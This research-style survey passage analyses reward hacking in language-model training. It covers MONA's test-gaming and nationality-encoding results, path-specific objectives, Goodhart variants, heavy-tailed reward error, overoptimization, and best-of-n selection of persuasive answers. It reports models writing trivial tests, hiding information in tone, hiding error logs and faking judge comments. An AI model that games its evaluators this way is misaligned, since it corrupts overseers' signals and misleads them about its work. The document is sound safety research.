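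The MONA experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward by passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, so the code passed without solving the problem. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

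In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision in the data. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, and MONA did not. But the encoding returned when the result of giving the summary to a frozen decision model replaced the overseer's approval. The policy learned to write summaries whose sentiment let that model make the right decision.

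Farquhar and colleagues describe this last setup as conceptually related to decoupled approval, and they also use it to argue against hindsight feedback. Their argument is fair when the policy can influence the outcomes being judged, but it doesn't apply to facts the policy can't change, such as a television's resolution. Their own design, MONA, has the opposite weakness, because the policy can persuade an overseer who judges plans by how they look. They say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply wins approval in a single step. MONA also prevents the policy from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

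A learned approver in such a design may be much less useful than a perfect one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approvers in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. With the best one, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

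### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, calculate a reward that leaves out one causal path. The designer first names a *delicate* part of the world, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent then earns what its action would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action:

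reward for *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*_default),

where *Z* is the delicate part. The designer can estimate *Z*_default by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how *Z* normally changes, or by keeping *Z* as it was before the action.

In the paper's first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short way. The path-specific reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the short way is worth nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

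For the tone-sensitive evaluator, this design would base the reward on the belief the evaluator would have formed if the answer had been worded plainly. A wrong answer would then receive 0.2 and a right one 0.9, whatever the tone. A developer could approximate this by having another model restate every answer plainly, without compliments, before the evaluator reads it. This would also deal with flattery in the reply, provided the restatement kept the substance. Hidden information is harder to handle because the default belief would have to be the one that a complete log produces, and a developer who could recover that log could simply show it to the evaluator.

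Farquhar and colleagues tested their method only on the ice-cream problem and a small simulation of a recommender. In the simulation, it slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that accidental influence on it does little harm. The method also requires a causal model, because experiments alone can't identify most path-specific effects that extend over several steps, and it requires someone to observe or estimate people's beliefs.

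### Whether useful explanation survives

The main objection to these designs is that a good explanation also works by changing the evaluator's belief. In the earlier invented example, replacing terse explanations with checkable ones raised Youden's *J* from 0.30 to 0.60. If the reward always used the belief that a terse answer would produce, the policy would gain nothing by making its work checkable.

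Path-specific objectives remove the policy's incentive to influence the evaluator's beliefs but don't forbid influence, so the policy can still explain its answers. However, a policy that isn't rewarded for clear explanations may stop giving them, as happened when training on correctness alone made a model's maths solutions almost unreadable.

A better approach is to block fewer kinds of influence. A designer can treat mood and tone as delicate but still let arguments affect the evaluation, although where to draw the line is partly an ethical choice and a policy can mislead with arguments too. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar concession in MONA by allowing the agent to explain an action before the overseer judges it, and they accept that this makes persuasion within a single step more likely.

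The objection mostly doesn't apply to hindsight feedback. The shopping chatbot still has to tell the user about the products, and an explanation that leads to a good purchase earns a good rating. Hindsight feedback seems the best of the designs when outcomes are visible and hard to fake, and it also has the strongest tests on language models.

A developer can also reward influence that makes beliefs more accurate. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares five measures of deception in conversations and uses reinforcement learning to reduce it. "Belief misalignment" agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.79. A reward based on such a measure would favour a clear explanation of a true answer and penalize an equally persuasive case for a false one. But calculating that reward requires knowing both the truth and what the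 listener believes.

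## Which Goodhart variant describes each case

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four of the failures that Goodhart's law covers, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It builds on a list that Garrabrant published in 2017. In each one, a *regulator* has a goal *G* but can act only on a metric *M*, and optimization breaks the statistical relationship between the two. In training, the developer is the regulator, the true reward is *G* and the observed reward is *M*.

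### Regressional Goodhart

Anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. The simple model is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is random noise. Suppose *G* and *X* are independent, both follow bell curves centred on zero, and their variances are 1 and 0.5. The expected goal value at a score of *m* is then

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* · Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*)).

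A score of 3 therefore implies an expected goal value of 3 · 1/1.5 = 2, and a score of 2 implies 1.33. Scores overstate quality, but the output with the highest score is still the best choice.

Random flips fit this model well. If a policy answers 60% of its questions correctly and an evaluator reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, the evaluator accepts 56 of every 100 answers, and 48 of those are correct. A pass therefore raises the probability that an answer is correct from 60% to about 86%, compared with 100% without the flips. Training weakens the effect of the flips because they average out over many evaluations.

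It is debatable whether this should be called Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's original list, argues that it should not, because an imperfect measure that was useful before selection remains just as useful afterwards. In the example above, the correlation between score and goal falls from 0.82 across all outputs to about 0.40 among the top 1% by score, but even there a higher score still predicts a better output.

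### When noise does real damage

Exogenous error can be more harmful than this. If random flips reduce Youden's *J* to zero, the policy learns nothing from the evaluator, and wrong answer keys push it towards wrong answers. When scores have no upper limit, the damage also depends on how large the rare errors are.

Suppose a bug adds a huge bonus to one answer in 1,000, chosen at random. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers gets the best of the ten or so with the bonus, not the best of all 10,000. If the size of the bonus also varies enormously, the developer gets the answer with the largest bonus, which on average is no better than an answer picked at random.

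Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. A bell curve is light-tailed. Suppose the developer keeps only outputs that score above some threshold, then raises the threshold further and further. If the error is independent of the true reward, there are two main results:

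- With sufficiently light-tailed error, the expected true reward rises without limit, provided that the true reward itself has no upper limit.
- With error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the expected true reward returns to its average before any selection.

A KL penalty does not rule out a policy that raises its measured reward without improving its true reward. Suppose the starting policy's outputs score above 1,000 one time in a billion. A new policy that writes such outputs one time in a thousand gains at least 1 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, for any average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves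 both. When the divergence is small, such a policy nearly always produces the same outputs as the starting policy, so its true reward need not improve.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that one open reward model gave to 16,000 ordinary texts, and the distribution looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

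The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they give an example of the possible consequences. True reward follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the mean receive a light-tailed random error with a variance of 4, and all other outputs are scored exactly. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The paper says that expected true reward approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy band need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score. Expected true reward is still bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the light-tailed error were independent.

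Dependence between the error and the goal can also do much more harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct an error that has the same mean and variance for every output but a heavier tail for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal value of the selected outputs falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and work through two cases. In one, goal and error jointly follow bell curves with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. At a high score *m*, the expected goal value is then approximately

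*m* · (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a score of 3 implies a goal value of 2 if *c* is zero, 1.88 if *c* is 0.25 and 2.25 if *c* is −0.25. Dependence changes how much the goal rises per point of score, but selecting for higher scores still raises it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the metric among the selected outputs goes to zero.

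However, their result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the same formula gives −0.75 for a score of 3, so the highest-scoring output is the worst choice even though neither the goal nor the error is heavy-tailed. In their other case, a single worked example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal value is smallest, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum.

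These theorems do not establish which evaluator errors are safe in training. "Independent" here means only that, among the starting policy's outputs, large errors are no more common on bad outputs than on good ones. A policy can still induce some errors that meet this condition. For example, a confident tone might be equally common in right and wrong answers and raise the score of both by the same amount. The tails of the error distribution are also not enough to show whether an error is safe. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, but the checker that rewarded the word "python" gave only 0 or 1, and accuracy still fell below 1%. Its errors were far from independent of the true reward, because it made them on wrong answers.

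### Extremal Goodhart

In the extremal variant, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant model a change of regime as

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* > *a*.

For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit can be accurate on every ordinary day and fail only in a storm. The metric can also be a simplification that was adequate for the cases its designers had seen, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *model insufficiency*.

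Reward models are obvious candidates, since developers fit them to one policy's outputs and then use them to train a policy that writes differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimization as moving the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better. It keeps rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

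Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a policy against the smaller ones. The large model's score, their stand-in for true reward, first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the stand-in for true reward after reinforcement learning was roughly

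*d* · (α − β · log *d*).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes its two coefficients, α and β, to different Goodhart variants. Regressional Goodhart makes true reward rise more slowly than observed reward, which lowers α. It cannot make true reward fall when the noise is Gaussian, so the paper attributes most of the fall, and therefore most of β, to extremal Goodhart.

The distinction affects which remedy is worth using. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements in each of *k* rounds would add β · *d* · log *k* to the final true reward and leave α unchanged. Fresh judgements would therefore repair extremal damage but not regressional damage. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

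Better answers alone can also take an evaluator outside the range where it is reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to notice, even when the models haven't been rewarded for being persuasive.

The arithmetic checker that accepted near misses is a clear extremal case, because its verdicts stopped tracking progress once nearly every answer fell within the tolerance.

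### Causal Goodhart and the best-of-*n* problem

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes and the intervention itself breaks the link between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places to intervene:

- **A shared cause.** Teaching general test-taking skills raises scores on two tests, and the scores then reveal less about each other.
- **An intermediary.** The goal affects the metric through some third thing, and the regulator sets that third thing directly.
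- **The metric itself.** A teacher changes the grades, which does nothing for learning. This is *metric manipulation*.

An assistant that hides its error messages fits the intermediary case, because the outcome of an installation affects the evaluator's score only through the log, which the assistant controls. Confident wording fits metric manipulation, because it raises the score without changing whether the answer is correct. On this reading, every induced error that works through presentation is a case of causal Goodhart.

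Manheim and Garrabrant, however, reserve the causal variant for interventions. If the regulator misunderstands the causes but only selects among existing cases, the result is regressional or extremal. This suggests testing any suspected causal failure by checking whether it disappears when the developer selects from outputs the policy already writes, instead of changing what it writes.

The test sometimes works well. Suppose long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers then tends to select an informative one, but padding the answers does not improve them. The phrase "to the result" in the arithmetic experiments followed this pattern. Answers containing it were better than average until training rewarded the phrase.

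Persuasion is harder to classify. In *best-of-n* selection, the developer has an unchanged policy write *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the evaluator accepts 20% of wrong answers in plain wording, 50% of wrong answers in confident wording, and at least 90% of right answers. Suppose also that, on a hard question, the policy is right 5% of the time and sounds confident half the time, whether or not it is right. The developer draws eight answers and keeps the one with the highest average approval.

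About two times in three, all eight answers are wrong. The one the developer keeps is then almost certainly a confident one, which the evaluator accepts 50% of the time, compared with 35% for a wrong answer picked at random. Selection has made the evaluator err more often on wrong answers, even though the policy has not changed and nobody has intervened on its tone. In this example, selection also raises accuracy from 5% to 34%, because a right answer outranks the wrong ones whenever it appears.

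In experiments, selection has misled evaluators even without training. When Gao and colleagues picked the answer a reward model scored highest from up to 60,000, their stand-in for true reward rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, much as it did in reinforcement learning. Zhou found that choosing the answer a judging model rated highest inflated that model's verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a judging model became less accurate as single advisers chose from more versions of an argument. All three studies used reward models or judging models instead of people, so the evidence that selection misleads human judges is weaker.

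By the sampling test, persuasive answers are a causal failure when training produces them and an extremal or regressional one when selection finds them. This is odd because the evaluator makes the same mistake about the same sentence either way. The test classifies the method of optimization. The cause of the error can be identified by changing only the wording and seeing whether the verdict changes. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify as either selection or intervention. Each step samples answers and favours the ones that scored well, which is selection, but thousands of steps change how the policy writes, which is intervention.

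It makes more sense to classify evaluator errors by their cause. If confident wording raises approval without making the answer more correct, the error is causal Goodhart, regardless of how the developer obtained the confident answer.

### Is the policy an adversary?

The adversarial variant involves another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent knows that the regulator will select on a metric and prepares for it. Suppose the metric is *G*ᵣ + *X*, where *G*ᵣ is the regulator's goal and *X* is an error. An agent with the goal *G*ₐ can favour cases in which *G*ₐ · *X* is large. When the regulator later selects for a high metric, it selects partly for a high *X*, and so also for what the agent wants.

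The other kind is the *cobra effect*, named after a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Here the regulator's own incentive creates the problem:

agent's goal after the incentive = agent's goal before it + regulator's metric.

The agent then finds and changes some other cause of the metric, one the regulator had overlooked or assumed would stay constant. A trained policy matches this description closely, with presentation as the overlooked cause. The starting model need not favour a high score, because the developer's reward supplies the incentive.

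Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart that uses metric manipulation, so the causal and adversarial labels can both apply to the same case. "Metric manipulation" describes what happened to the score, and "cobra effect" adds that somebody's incentive caused it.

Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its evaluator. They excluded this case from their results because they considered their models too weak for such strategies. Their models were GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the exclusion doesn't apply to current systems. They also warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might break down for more capable models.

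Other papers put less weight on intent. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies models that exploit gaps in regulations without instruction, because doing so maximizes their reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the gap between measured and true quality as a property of the evaluator alone.

The critic of Garrabrant's list objected that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and proposed splitting it, for example by separating a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place from one that only pushes in the wrong direction during optimization. In a comment on the critique, Manheim conceded that the category needed more work. He also argued that failures involving several agents are single-agent kinds of failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

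The objection is particularly strong for trained policies. Manheim and Garrabrant also define a *non-causal* cobra effect, in which an agent under the regulator's incentive causes extremal failures or makes regressional ones worse. Reinforcement learning always gives the policy its incentive, so almost every failure in training would count as some kind of cobra effect, and the label, though correct, would not distinguish one case from another.

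Whether a policy anticipates its evaluator still matters, because a policy that does might behave well during an audit and badly afterwards. The arithmetic model wrote Python everywhere, so it would have failed any audit. Selective behaviour does not prove anticipation. Williams and colleagues' policy encouraged harmful habits only in the users who rewarded it, and ordinary benchmarks did not detect this, but the users' ratings are enough to explain what it learned. Kenton and colleagues' policy is harder to classify because it inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. This looks like active manipulation in Gao and colleagues' sense, even if the policy learned it by trial and error.

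Mateusz avoids the question in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* by classifying what the regulator got wrong. A *structural* error is a missing or mistaken causal link, such as the one from tone to approval. A *functional* error has the right links but the wrong relationship, as when a checker scores a near miss the same as the right answer. The third kind is a mistake about randomness, such as assuming that huge errors are rarer than they are. Mateusz considers simple additive noise relatively mild because it does not change which action is best. This scheme is easier to apply to evaluator errors than the four variants are, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that finds a missing link by chance from one that searches for it.

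### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives the mechanism for each case. It leaves out "cobra effect", which would apply to nearly every row where a policy learned from the reward.

| Case | Does the error repeat? | What it depends on | More frequent after training? | Did true reward fall? | Best-fitting variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips with *J* above zero | No, redrawn | Correctness only | No | Usually not; it rose more slowly | Regressional |
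| Wrong answer keys | Yes | Task and final answer | Yes, where the policy could match the key | Sometimes | None |
| Checker that accepts near misses | Yes | Size of the mistake | Yes | No, levelled off; fell in one model | Extremal |
| Checker that rewards "Certainly" | Yes | Wording | Yes | No, levelled off | Causal |
| Checker that rewards "python" | Yes | Wording | Yes | Yes | Causal, with a side effect |
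| Short test suites for small programs | Yes | Task and program | No | No | Regressional |
| Train puzzles with a lenient checker | Yes | Form of the answer | Yes | No, levelled off | Causal |
| Hidden error messages | Yes, in the model | Contents of the log | Predicted | Predicted | Causal, through an intermediary |
| Human judges after RLHF | On average | Argument or code | Yes | No, barely changed | Causal for arguments, unclear for code |
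| Reward models that penalize hedging | Yes | Wording | Not tested | Not tested | Causal, if training exploits it |
| Approval from simulated users | On average | Wording and user | Yes | Yes | Causal |
| The withdrawn GPT-4o update | On average | Wording and user | Probably | Yes, by OpenAI's standard | Probably causal |

The columns on frequency and true reward can disagree, because a policy can produce more accepted errors and more correct answers at once. Suppose the evaluator accepts 50% of outputs at first and 80% later, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Accepted errors grow from 5% to 24% of all outputs, but correct answers also grow, from 45% to 56%. With *p* as the share of outputs accepted and *q* as the wrong share of those, Moya and colleagues show that correct answers decline only while

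*p* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t*.

The left side is what the policy loses as accepted outputs shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is what it gains from having more outputs accepted. The analysis assumes that the evaluator never rejects a correct answer.

**Wrong answer keys.** By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect requires optimization to break a relationship that held before. On a question with a wrong key, the reward never tracked correctness, so the damage comes from a mistake in the reward rather than a Goodhart effect.

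Pure metric manipulation does not affect the goal, and this is roughly what happened with the word "Certainly". With the word "python", manipulation explains why the reward rose but not why accuracy collapsed, so the table also lists a side effect.

**Short test suites.** In Zhang's runs, most of the mistakes that passed the tests were ones the untrained model already made, which is selection for the gap between score and quality. If longer training made those mistakes more common, the failure would be causal instead, as in the train puzzles.

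**Hidden error messages.** The entries come from calculations and simulations without a language model, so they are predictions. Authors also disagree about how to label such cases. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers raters who see an assistant promise to read each file individually but can't see whether it does, and calls the failure regressional. That label would fit if the unseen behaviour varied like noise, but the causal label fits better when the policy decides what the rater sees, as it does with a log.

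**Human judges.** Causal Goodhart fairly clearly describes the question-answering result in Wen and colleagues' study, since only the argument for the wrong answer changed. The programming result is less clear. The students' easy tests, which would resemble the short test suites, may explain it as much as the harder-to-read code does.
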